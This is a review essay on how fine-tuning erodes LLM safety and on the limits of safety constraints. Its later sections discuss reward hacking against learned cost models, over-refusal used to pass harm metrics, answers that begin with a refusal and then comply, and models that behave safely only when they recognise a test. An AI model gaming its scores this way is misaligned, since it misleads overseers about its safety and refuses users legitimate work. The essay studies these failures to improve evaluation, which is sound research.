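Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the new data is harmless. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two chat models on programming, German summaries and science questions, one after another, in all six possible orders. The share of harmful requests the models complied with rose in every order, on average from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral-7B. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found a similar effect with other harmless datasets, and a larger one when the data included harmful examples.

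*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several explanations for why models lose safety in fine-tuning. Safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer and a small part of the network, so later training can easily overwrite it. Models also tend to drift back towards what they learned in pre-training, which used far more data.

Part of the lost safety may be a general shift towards compliance. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B refused 72% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 12% afterwards. A test with only harmful prompts would record this shift as lost safety and miss the drop in over-refusal.

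A relative limit has practical advantages. Comparing two models on the same prompts separates the effect of fine-tuning from the difficulty of the prompts. The developer also doesn't have to decide how much harm is acceptable, because the limit is measured from the reference model's level of harm, whether that level is good or bad.

### The number each method sets

During training, a developer can limit either the safety loss on a proxy dataset or the distance between the new weights and the reference model's weights. Chen and colleagues analysed both. For a distance of at most ε₂, they proved that

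lost safety after fine-tuning ≤ L · ε₂ + lost safety of the reference model

where L is the steepest rate at which the safety loss changes near the reference weights. The last term means that the guarantee can never be better than the reference model itself. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues replaced the limit with a penalty on squared distance, so they never had to choose a value for ε₂.

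*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) sets a limit that is easier to interpret. After each round of fine-tuning, the method measures what share of 200 harmful prompts the model refuses. If this refusal rate is more than 5% below the original model's, the method briefly trains the model on safety examples.

Other methods repair a model after fine-tuning. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu et al., 2024) subtracts a base model's weights from those of its chat version and treats the difference as the direction of safety. It projects each layer's update onto that direction, and replaces the update with the projection if the cosine similarity between the two is below a threshold τ. The weight difference also includes everything else the chat model learned, such as how to follow instructions.

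The right τ is hard to know in advance. *SafeMERGE* (2025) tuned it between 0.1 and 1.0, while *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) used 0.85 for some subject areas and 0.95 for others. *Dialectics of Alignment* also used a different chat model as its reference because the obvious choice gave poor results. Hsu and colleagues found that a good balance required projecting about 11% of layers in Llama-2 and up to 35% in Llama-3. A newer method, *CSULoRA* (2026), gradually weakens the suspect parts of an update instead of removing them.

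*Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes SafePatching, a method that starts by training two copies of a model on the same harmful data. One copy learns to avoid the harmful answers and the other learns to give them. The changes in the first copy become a patch for safety, and those in the second become a patch against over-refusal. The method then adds selected parts of both patches to the original model. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, this cut the success rate of attacks from 24% to 7.25% and refusals on one set of harmless prompts from 8% to 3.3%. The 7.25% resulted from the chosen settings, though, not from a target set in advance.

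*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) adds a small side network to a fine-tuned model without changing the model's weights. The network uses the model's internal activity to score each prompt from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful), and the system refuses prompts that score above a cutoff. On one test set, the original Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 4.0% of harmful prompts, its fine-tuned versions to 22.4% on average, and the repaired versions to 0.1%. Task accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on average, but by 3.5 points on a news classification task. Accuracy results on ordinary tasks do little to show how often the system refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

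| Method | What its number controls | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-distance limit | how far the weights may move | none set; a penalty took its place |
| SafeAnchor | how far the refusal rate may fall below the original's | 5% |
| Safe LoRA | how similar an update must be to its projection to survive | 0.1 to 1.0 in later work |
| SafePatching | how much of each patch to keep, and how strongly to apply it | five settings |
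| HyperSafe | the prompt score at which the system refuses | 0.5 |

Only SafeAnchor's number directly limits how much the model's measured behaviour can change. With the others, a developer has to run the finished model on test prompts to find out how safe it is.

### A limit on how many examples get worse

*Beyond Average Safety*, by Taha Entesari and Mahyar Fazlyab of Johns Hopkins University, applies a chance constraint to lost safety. Its safety dataset pairs prompts with approved answers. For each pair i, the degradation is

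Δᵢ = log P_ref(approved answer) − log P_new(approved answer)

where P_ref and P_new are the probabilities that the reference model and the new model give to that answer. The constraint allows Δᵢ to exceed τ for at most a share α of the pairs. Entesari and Fazlyab chose τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, so no more than 5% of approved answers may become more than about 10% less likely.

Training can't use that share directly, because it jumps whenever a pair crosses the line and stays flat in between, which leaves no gradient to follow. They therefore replaced it with a ramp and required that

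average of max(0, 1 + β(Δᵢ − τ)) ≤ α

The ramp is never negative, and it is at least 1 for every pair whose degradation exceeds τ, so its average is at least the share of such pairs. Any model that meets the new condition therefore also meets the chance constraint. The setting β determines how steep the ramp is.

Let g be the ramp's average minus α, so that the constraint holds when g is at most 0, and let ∇L and ∇g be the gradients of the task loss and of g. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights in the direction −∇L. If that would raise g too quickly, the method corrects the direction to

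−∇L − λ∇g, with λ = max(0, (κg − ∇g · ∇L) / ‖∇g‖²)

This is the smallest change that satisfies the safety condition. The method recalculates the multiplier λ at every step, so λ doesn't accumulate past violations as the usual multiplier does. Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to the inverse of the learning rate, so each step should, to a first approximation, remove any violation completely. But the method can still break the constraint because it estimates both gradients from ten examples at a time. The extra calculation roughly doubles the training time.

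They tested the method on Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first trained each model on 5,000 BeaverTails pairs labelled safe and used the result as the reference. They then fine-tuned that reference model on 1,000 examples, half from an ordinary task and half harmful. The ordinary tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news stories by topic, and solving school maths problems. The same 5,000 safe pairs served as the safety dataset for the constraint.

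To measure harm, they collected answers to 700 new harmful prompts and used a classifier to estimate the probability that each answer fell into each category of harm. They counted an answer as harmful if any of these probabilities was above 0.4. The ranges in the table cover the three tasks.

| Model | Original | Reference, after safety training | Fine-tuned without a defence | Fine-tuned with the constraint |
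|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 43.0% | 35.0% | 54.5–63.7% | 34.0–36.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43.4% | 54.6% | 67.0–68.1% | 53.6–54.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 78.6% | 89.4–91.5% | 77.6–79.4% |

The constraint kept every model within about a percentage point of its reference, even though half the training data was harmful. This is strong evidence that the method can stop further losses of safety under heavy attack. When the share of harmful examples in the sentiment task rose from 5% to 50%, the harm rate of the constrained Qwen-3.5-4B rose from 31% to 34%, while without a defence it rose from 43% to 55%.

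The constraint also lowered the models' accuracy in maths. Qwen-3.5-4B solved 63% of the test problems after unconstrained fine-tuning and 27% with the constraint, slightly less than the 28% it had solved before fine-tuning. Some rival defences lowered accuracy further. Safe LoRA kept harm at almost the same level as the constraint did, but the model solved only 13.5% of the problems.

### What the 5% controls

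With the chosen settings, the ramp turns into something simpler. Substituting β = 10 and τ = 0.1 gives

1 + 10(Δᵢ − 0.1) = 10Δᵢ

The 1 and the τ cancel, and the constraint becomes

average of max(0, Δᵢ) ≤ 0.005

Entesari and Fazlyab argue against limiting averages, but the constraint they trained with limits a rectified average. It guarantees that at most 5% of pairs get worse by more than 0.1, but it is usually much stricter. If every pair got worse by 0.01, no pair would exceed 0.1, yet the model would break the constraint. However, the constraint would allow one pair in a thousand to get worse by 5 if no other pair got worse. Getting worse by 5 makes a pair's approved answer about 150 times less likely.

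In either form, the 5% limit applies to approved answers that become less likely than they were under the reference model. This is a different quantity from the 34% harm rate for Qwen-3.5-4B, which is the share of the new model's answers to new prompts that the classifier flagged. A model that copies its reference exactly has no degradation, even if the reference's answers are very harmful.

Entesari and Fazlyab also varied τ from 0 to 0.2 and α from 1% to 20% for Qwen-3.5-4B on the sentiment task, and the harm rate stayed between 30% and 35%. It was 31.3% at α = 1% and 31.4% at α = 20%. Much of the variation may be due to chance, since runs with the main settings had a standard deviation of about three percentage points. They present this stability as robustness, which is useful in a training method. But a safety threshold is supposed to control the level of harm, and τ and α hardly do so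 in this range.

Also by this formula, the reference model itself fails the constraint in four of the tested settings. Its degradation is 0 on every pair, so its ramp average is max(0, 1 − βτ). With β = 10 and τ = 0.05, that is 0.5, ten times the allowed 0.05. In those four settings, the model being trained must improve on the reference to comply, so "degradation" no longer describes what τ permits. Testing much looser limits, with τ at 1 or 5, would show where the constraint stops holding harm near the reference level.

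### When the reference model is worse than the original

For two of the three models, safety training raised the harm rate, from 55.3% to 78.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 43.4% to 54.6% for Qwen-3.5-9B. The constraint then kept the harm rates near these higher levels. A developer who compared the finished Llama only with its reference would conclude that fine-tuning had not made it less safe, even though it gave 22 to 24 more harmful answers per hundred prompts than the original model.

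The data may explain the rise. The approved answers in BeaverTails came from the much weaker Alpaca-7B, and many may have been harmless attempts to answer prompts that a newer model would have refused. A model trained to imitate them could refuse less often.

Qwen-3.5-4B seems to be the exception, but its improvement depends on the classifier's cutoff. Safety training lowered the share of answers scoring above 0.4 from 43% to 35% and raised the 95th percentile score from 0.824 to 0.867. With a cutoff of 0.85, the model would therefore have looked worse after safety training.

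Many answers also score close to the cutoff of 0.4, which comes from the original BeaverTails evaluation. With a cutoff of 0.5, about a quarter of the constrained model's answers on the sentiment task would have counted as harmful, instead of 34%. Aliev and colleagues used the same classifier on 700 BeaverTails prompts and found a harm rate of 4.0% for the original Llama-3-8B, compared with the 55.3% that Entesari and Fazlyab report for the original Llama-3.1-8B. The two models are closely related, so differences in the prompts, cutoff or generation method probably explain much of the gap. Comparisons within each paper are therefore more reliable than the absolute rates.

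Starting from a safer reference did not always make the fine-tuned model safer. Entesari and Fazlyab repeated the experiment with references produced by Antibody, a method that makes models more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. They note that their constraint is "indifferent to how the reference was produced". The Antibody version of Qwen-3.5-4B had a harm rate of 20.4% before constrained fine-tuning and between 34.7% and 37.8% afterward, about the same as when fine-tuning started from the original reference. For the other two models, the safer reference led to a safer result, but the harm rate still rose by 12 to 22 percentage points.

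Entesari and Fazlyab suggest two reasons. The probabilities of approved answers evidently don't capture all the extra safety, and a reference that already fits those answers better may need a smaller τ, which they did not retune. The first is more troubling for relative limits in general, because a model can keep approved answers as likely as before and still give harmful answers more often.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado show how a model can inherit too much compliance or too much refusal from its reference. In one version of their experiment, they trained each model to keep matching the original model's output probabilities on 500 safety-related examples. Mistral-7B, which had complied with 52.1% of harmful requests, still complied with 46.7%. Llama-3-8B complied with only 4.9%, but it still refused 75% of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

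Training on good example answers cut Mistral's harmful compliance to 1.0% but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 13% to 66%. Staying close to the reference model is a poor goal when the reference is as weak as Mistral, so the developer also needs an absolute limit. For Llama, a second limit, on over-refusal, would matter more.

### Small losses that add up

A relative limit also has to specify which earlier version serves as the reference after several updates. Suppose that each update may reduce a safety score by up to 5%. If the comparison is always with the original, the total loss can never exceed 5%. If each new version becomes the reference for the next, the score after n updates can fall to

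0.95ⁿ × the original score

which is 77% of the original after five updates and 60% after ten. Every update would have passed its test.

A trial may approve a new drug if it is at most slightly worse than the current one, and after a series of such approvals the standard treatment may be much worse than it used to be. Medical statisticians call this "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same problem for diagnostic software that its makers keep updating. They considered one policy that compares each update with the first approved version and another that compares it with the current version. In their simulations, bio-creep was common under simple policies that did not control the rate of wrong approvals.

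Their approval rule passes an update if it is better on at least one measure and no more than a set margin worse on any other. An AI developer who asks for more usefulness with only slightly less safety is applying the same rule, and a long series of updates could keep trading safety for usefulness. Each test may also, by chance, pass an update that exceeds the margin. Comparing each update with the first version instead leaves later improvements unprotected, so the model can fall back to just below where it started.

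Guo and colleagues' results show how easily a series of small safety losses could pass. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law, programming, finance and science in turn. Their safety score averages the refusal rate, truthfulness and freedom from bias.

| Method | Original | Medicine | Law | Programming | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
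| SafeGrad | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

SafeGrad removes the parts of each update that conflict with safety training. It lost about seven points per update, compared with an average of 13 for ordinary LoRA, but the losses added up to 37 points after five updates. Guo and colleagues applied Safe LoRA after each of the first three updates, and its final score was 61.3.

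SafeAnchor did far better, but its losses also added up. No single update lowered its score by more than 3%, so all five would pass a 5% limit if each were compared with the previous version. The total loss from the original model is 10.7%, and the score falls below 95% of the original at the third update. Guo and colleagues do compare with the original model, but they check only the refusal rate on 200 prompts, which can miss a decline in the broader score. Their method also penalizes changes in the model's answers to safety prompts, but it measures those changes from the previous version and so allows gradual drift.

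A fixed reference seems able to stop this drift. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained each model to match the output probabilities of its original version throughout, both models complied with slightly fewer harmful requests after three tasks than at the start. Without that training, the damage from each task depended heavily on the tasks before it. Llama's harmful compliance rose to 10.4% when it learned science questions first, but averaged 47.7% when it learned them last. Testing an update on a fresh copy of a model can therefore badly underestimate the update's effect on a model that has already had several others.

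## How safety constraints are met without making a model safer

Comparing every update with the original model prevents drift only in what the developers measure. A model can meet a limit on measured cost without becoming safer. It may learn to give harmful answers that the cost model scores as safe, to refuse almost everything, or to behave well only when it recognises a test. The people running the test can also choose a threshold, dataset or judge after seeing which ones the model passes.

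### How training exploits a learned score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a chatbot is trained for too long against an imperfect score. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so a large reward model supplied the "true" score instead. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on 90,000 pairs of answers labelled by the large model, then optimised a chatbot against each smaller model. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell.

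In one version of the experiment, the chatbot wrote n answers to each prompt and the system kept the one with the highest learned score. The true score then followed the formula

gain in true score = D(a − bD)

where a and b are constants and D measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence). By this formula the gain peaks at D = a/(2b) and is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the term bD becomes b log D.

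Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher true scores. A penalty for drifting from the original model, which Safe RLHF also uses, helped no more than stopping training early would have. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. However, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of the amount of comparison data, so a developer can't use their results to work out how many labels would make a given amount of training safe.

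These experiments concern usefulness scores, but a cost model learns from similar data and makes similar mistakes. A constraint also pushes training toward answers that exploit those mistakes. The risky prompt from earlier had three possible answers: a refusal (reward 0, cost −4), safe partial help (reward 2, cost −1) and harmful compliance (reward 3, cost +5). A fourth answer might be just as harmful and rewarding as compliance, but the cost model wrongly scores it at −1.

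With d = 0, the best policy always gives the fourth answer. It earns the full reward of 3, as it would without a constraint, and its measured cost is one unit below the limit. Tightening the threshold to −1 does not change the best policy. At −3, the model refuses two-thirds of the time and otherwise gives the misjudged harmful answer, whereas in the original example it gave partial help.

The Lagrangian method favours answers with a high value of reward minus λ times learned cost. If the cost model scores an answer e units too low, the error has the same effect as λe of extra reward. A stricter threshold usually means a higher multiplier λ, which increases the effect of the same error. In the original example, λ was 1/6 at the looser thresholds and 2/3 at the stricter ones, so tightening made each unit of error count four times as much. Accuracy on a typical test set is therefore a poor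 guide to how well a constraint will hold. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a learned score has to be reliable in the parts of the output space that optimisation "will actively seek out".

Training also uses up any unused allowance, because the multiplier shrinks once the average cost is below d. Dai and colleagues count this as an advantage because it keeps training from pushing harmlessness too far, and it puts less pressure on the cost model than minimising cost outright would. But it also means that a model that is safer than required will become less safe if harmful responses earn more reward. Any margin for errors in the cost model therefore has to be built into d.

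### Evidence from harm scores

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) tested a safety limit on each individual answer. The system generated up to 256 answers to each of 714 harmful prompts, discarded those that the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 didn't rate as safe enough, and returned the remaining answer that Safe RLHF's reward model scored highest. A separate classifier then judged whether the returned answer was safe.

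When the system had one answer to choose from, 9.1% of the returned answers were unsafe despite passing the filter. The share rose to 13.4% when it had 256. The filter was the same throughout, so the increase came from the search for reward. The system returned an unsafe answer because no safe one had passed in only 1.6% of cases. In the other 11.7%, a safe answer was available but an unsafe one had a higher reward.

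A calculation in the paper shows how small the filter's error rate can be. Suppose that one answer in a hundred is unsafe, passes the filter and outscores every safe answer. Then the system returns an unsafe answer with a probability of at least

1 − 0.99^N

which is 63% for N = 100 and 99% for N = 500. The filter's average accuracy hardly matters here. What matters is whether the answers it wrongly lets through are the ones with the highest reward.

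That condition doesn't always hold. When Wachi and colleagues replaced the reward model with a newer one and changed nothing else, the unsafe share at 256 answers was 6.8%, lower than with no search. So a safety limit can hold with one measure of usefulness and fail with another, even when the cost, dataset and threshold are the same.

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied training rather than selection. They trained two small chatbots, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to lower the probability of harm that Jev, a commercial safety judge, assigned to their responses to harmful prompts. There was no threshold, so training put more pressure on the score than a constraint would. They looked especially at harmful responses that Jev passed with at least 93% confidence, because no routine check would send those to a stronger judge.

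The results were better than the theory might suggest. In the main run, harm that the judge, Jev, confidently missed fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts, as measured by a separate classifier, Qwen3Guard. It fell in all 11 runs of this kind, and the drop was statistically significant in seven. But the harm that Jev could detect usually fell faster, so Jev missed a growing share of the harm that remained. Jev's score therefore becomes a worse guide to the remaining harm as training goes on.

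But when Lee and colleagues turned the same probabilities into a yes-or-no reward (1 if the probability of harm was below 50%, 0 otherwise), confidently missed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs with Llama. The rate of harmful answers on the HarmBench benchmark still fell, from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have approved both models.

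This matters for limits on the share of harmful answers, because the simplest way to train with such a limit is with a yes-or-no cost. The evidence is weak. It comes from two runs with one small model, and the rise was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, where a second classifier found no significant change. Still, it may be wiser to train with the probability of harm as the cost and count harmful answers only when checking the result.

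### How well the remedies for score exploitation work

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot trained for too long against one fixed pair of scores easily starts reward hacking, meaning that it gets high scores without the quality they are supposed to measure. They therefore chose among versions of the chatbot from different points in a training run, looking for one that had trained enough but not too much.

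The human evaluation is the valuable part of this selection. The combined cost model that supplemented it was trained on much the same labels as the cost models used in training, so it probably makes many of the same mistakes. It also matched only 86% of safety labels. Dai and colleagues don't compare the versions they chose with those they rejected, so we can't tell how much harm the selection prevented.

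Retraining the cost model in each round can also correct the errors that training has just exploited. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining reward models repeatedly slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller gain.

Another option is to make the score pessimistic, so that answers it can't rate reliably get a bad rating. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) warns that too much pessimism makes training reject good policies as well. With a cost model, that would probably mean more refusals of harmless requests.

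Wachi and colleagues propose limiting how strongly the search can favour particular answers. Let κ be the unsafe share of the answers that pass the filter, and let K be the average factor by which the search makes the chosen answers more likely. They prove that

unsafe share of returned answers ≤ κ + √((K − 1) · κ(1 − κ))

however many answers the system generates. The guarantee is loose. If 5% of the passing answers are unsafe and the search makes the chosen answers twice as likely on average, the bound is 27%. In the experiments, the method kept harm closer to the filter's own error rate with Safe RLHF's reward model, but with the newer reward model it did worse than the plain search, at 8.7% compared with 6.8%.

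Developers can check for this problem with a held-out judge, one that played no part in training. Lee and colleagues' results show why developers need such a judge and why one isn't enough. When the researchers trained Llama against the open classifier WildGuard instead of Jev, the rate of confidently missed harm didn't change according to Qwen3Guard, but it doubled in one of two runs, from 0.95% to 2.01%, according to a second held-out judge, gpt-oss-120b. They would have missed this increase with Qwen3Guard alone.

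Different judges also tend to miss the same harmful responses. Before training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of those 30, but would have been expected to miss about three if its errors were independent of Jev's. After training, Jev confidently passed ten responses that people labelled harmful. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, and two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught one.

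Human judgement is an imperfect standard here too. The two annotators agreed only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.21), and they never both labelled the same confidently passed response harmful. Of the responses that Qwen3Guard flagged and Jev confidently passed, the final human labels marked 13.3% as harmful. The held-out classifiers therefore overstated missed harm, by a factor of seven to nine according to Lee and colleagues. The strongest judges still missed nearly all of the cases that people did find. The overstatement matters more for setting a threshold than for spotting a trend, because a 1% limit means something different under each judge.

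Testing on new prompts shows whether a model has only learned the right answers to familiar ones, but it doesn't expose the cost model's errors if the same cost model scores the new answers. The central theorem in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* has a similar limitation. It guarantees that a large enough fixed penalty will keep the average learned cost close to the threshold or below it, but a harmful answer that the classifier scores as safe counts as safe in the proof.

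### Refusing as a way to pass

A model can also get a low harm score, without any scoring error, by refusing to answer. A chatbot that refuses everything gets a perfect result on a test that contains only harmful prompts. If the test also includes harmless prompts, refusing those may still lower the total harm score. Suppose a refusal scores −4 on any prompt and an ordinary answer to a harmless question scores −2. Each harmless question the model refuses then lowers the total by 2, which can offset part of the score for a harmful answer elsewhere.

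Several papers list over-refusal as a form of reward hacking. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) includes overly cautious replies among its examples, and *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names over-refusal as one of the main failures in models that answer questions about images. According to *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026), training a model for safety only on hostile prompts can teach it to start every reply with a refusal. In the paper's example, Llama-3.1-70B refused a school maths question it could otherwise solve, about children following an ice cream truck.

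Lee and colleagues measured refusals before and after training on two sets of harmless prompts. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, and OR-Bench-Hard has 1,319 prompts that models are especially likely to refuse by mistake. The table gives the results of two training runs for each method.

| Model and training | Harmful answers on HarmBench | Refusals on XSTest | Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard | Wins against the original on ordinary tasks |
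|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 28.7% | 8.0% | 28.7% | – |
| Llama, harm score | 4.0%, 15.3% | 6.0%, 7.2% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Llama, harm score and helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 6.8%, 8.0% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
| Qwen, original | 24.0% | 8.4% | 17.9% | – |
| Qwen, harm score | 5.3%, 4.7% | 10.0%, 20.8% | 47.8%, 76.9% | 16.8%, 19.7% |
| Qwen, harm score and helpfulness | 2.7%, 11.7% | 24.4%, 10.4% | 70.2%, 26.6% | 44.1%, 46.5% |

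The Qwen model trained on the harm score did well in the first column, but in its second run it refused more than three quarters of the difficult harmless prompts, up from 18%. It did so even though 60% of the training prompts were borderline or ordinary requests on which it lost reward for refusing. Llama refused slightly less after the same training, so over-refusal isn't inevitable. But its answers to ordinary requests got worse and lost most comparisons with the original model's.

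Rewarding helpfulness on the harmless prompts repaired most of that damage. It did not reliably reduce over-refusal, and Lee and colleagues list refusals of borderline prompts as an open problem. Sending Jev's uncertain verdicts to GPT-4o-mini made over-refusal worse for Llama, which then refused 50% and 39% of OR-Bench-Hard, without a clear gain in safety. GPT-4o-mini had labeled 58% of the harmless responses in the uncertain range harmful. These models are small, and larger ones may be better at distinguishing borderline requests from harmful ones.

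A more direct remedy is to pair the limit on harm with a limit on over-refusal. If a model refuses a fixed share q of requests, whether or not they are harmful, it complies with a share 1 − q of the harmful requests and refuses a share q of the harmless ones, so the two rates always add up to 100%. Limits of 5% on harmful compliance and 10% on over-refusal add up to only 15%, so a model can meet both only by telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

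How well the pair works depends on the harmless prompts used to measure over-refusal. In its first run, the Qwen model trained on the harm score refused 10.0% of XSTest prompts, barely more than the original, and would have met a 10% limit, but its refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 18% to 48%. None of these experiments trained with an explicit limit on over-refusal, so they are better evidence that one is needed than of how well it would work.

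Some answers also look like refusals but are no safer. In the runs with WildGuard, most of the harm that only gpt-oss-120b detected was in responses that began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled 18 of 310 such responses unsafe. Dai and colleagues' first-round chatbot likewise declined a question about murder weapons and then discussed them. They regard this as a stage models pass through while becoming more helpful and more harmless. A judge that puts too much weight on the opening words would count such answers as progress, so judges need testing on answers that partly refuse and partly comply.

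### Models that recognise a test

A constraint also relies on the model behaving the same way when nobody is measuring. If the model can tell a test from ordinary use, it can meet the limit on the test and exceed it elsewhere. Suppose it gives harmful answers to 20% of harmful requests in real use, but recognises 90% of the test prompts and answers all of those safely. Its measured harm rate is then 2%, which is within a limit of 5%.

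This can happen without anything like an intention to deceive. Training lowers cost only on the prompts it uses, and if those prompts share a recognisable style, the model may learn to be careful only with that style. The AdvBench results described earlier fit this explanation, because most of the safe behaviour disappeared when the prompts lost their openly criminal wording. Deliberate evasion would be harder to detect, because a model that was good at it would also do well on new prompts in the old style.

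The usual remedy is a test set that closely resembles real use. Developers can then compare the harm rate on the test with the rate in a reviewed sample of real conversations. A large gap is a warning that the test result doesn't carry over to real use, whatever the cause. Finding no gap is less informative if serious harm is rare. A test that seems realistic to the people who wrote it may also still differ from real use in ways a model can detect.

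### Choosing the numbers after seeing the results

Developers can get a passing result without changing the model. They can switch judges, move a classifier's cutoff or add harmless prompts to dilute the average.

Choosing among training runs has the same effect. In the table above, two runs of the same method with Llama had harm rates of 4.0% and 15.3% on HarmBench, so a developer with a 5% limit could report only the first. Versions of a model from the same run can vary even more. Lee and colleagues found that these versions often differed more than the reward methods being compared. This complicates Dai and colleagues' remedy, because picking the version that scores best on a small test set partly selects for luck. The final check therefore needs enough prompts that weren't used to pick the version.

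Researchers can do all of this in good faith, since trying several thresholds is a reasonable way to learn their effects. It becomes a problem when they then use the same results as evidence that the model is safe.

A less visible choice is to evaluate a model with a score related to the one used to train it. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the cost model used in training rated far more of a Safe RLHF model's responses safe than GPT-4o did, though the two mostly rated responses to different prompts. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports that its cost model was about eight times as good as Safe RLHF's at identifying unsafe responses on a benchmark the team built. But the benchmark follows the same strict definition of unsafe content that the team used to train the cost model, which gives that model an advantage. The paper's results on XSTest, which other researchers built, are more persuasive,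 as are its human comparisons, in which evaluators preferred its chatbot about 60% of the time.

### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

Developers also choose which benchmarks count as safety benchmarks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argue that many of these benchmarks mostly measure capability, so a developer can present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. To test this, they combined 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, which accounted for 71% of the variation in 26 chat models' scores on those benchmarks. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score.

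| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | equal treatment in decisions | 33% |
| HarmBench, three versions | refusing harmful requests under attack | −28% to −43% |
| Sycophancy | not just agreeing with the user | −67% |
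| WMDP, three subjects | lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −81% to −88% |

Higher scores mean safer models in every row, so a negative correlation means more capable models did worse. About half the benchmarks in the study had high positive correlations.

Small differences in what a benchmark measures can change the result. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a correlation of 96% with accuracy. The score is the sum of two terms, one of which shrinks whenever a model gets more answers right. Only the other term measures calibration, and its square root had a correlation of just 20% with accuracy. A developer could therefore cite a better Brier score as evidence of better calibration when the model had only become more accurate.

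Ren and colleagues also give an example from practice: BBQ, a test of social bias that includes ambiguous questions and a control set in which the text makes the answer clear. The control set mostly measures reading comprehension, and BBQ's creators presented it as a comparison for the ambiguous questions, but Google DeepMind reported results on it as a safety metric.

The finding is less damaging to the constraints in this field than the headline suggests. Harm limits usually concern refusals of dangerous requests, as in HarmBench, where the correlation with capability was slightly negative (−30%, which is hard to distinguish from zero with so few models). An improvement can also be real when the correlation is high. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off, and a limit on falsehoods is still useful whether or not the developer deserves credit. The objection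 is strongest when a benchmark is used as a proxy for something else, such as when accuracy on TruthfulQA is treated as evidence of honesty.

The negative correlations suggest the opposite mistake. A weak model can meet a limit on dangerous knowledge just because it knows very little. The same limit then gets harder to meet with each generation, so an earlier model's pass is not evidence that the next model will pass.

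Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that developers claim progress on safety only if it exceeds what greater capability would bring. They doubt that such norms will last, because researchers dropped a similar one in earlier work on robustness to corrupted images. The correlations can also be skewed by the choice of models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, an apparent conflict between two agent benchmarks disappeared in a larger set of models. A simpler safeguard is to compare versions of the same starting model with and without the constraint, which holds most of its capability fixed.

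### Fixing the rules in advance

The standard way to avoid choosing numbers after seeing the results is to register them beforehand. Gao and colleagues' test of their formula shows why this helps. A curve will almost always fit the data that suggested it, but their formula also predicted results for 60 times as many answers as they had seen.

Lee and colleagues did something similar with a threshold. Before training, they decided to use the lowest confidence level at which Jev was right at least 95% of the time on 100 labelled examples. That level was 93%. When a new version of Jev appeared, applying the rule again would have lowered the threshold to 86% because of one or two examples, and they had no reason to think the judge had changed that much. The new version still met the 95% requirement at the old threshold, so they kept the threshold at 93%, which avoided loosening the check because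 of noise.

They acknowledge that this was the only rule they fixed in advance. They developed their criteria for deciding whether a training run passes from the same experiments they applied them to, so the criteria still need testing on new experiments. There is also no comparison between models approved under registered thresholds and models approved without them, so the case for registration in AI safety rests mostly on principle.

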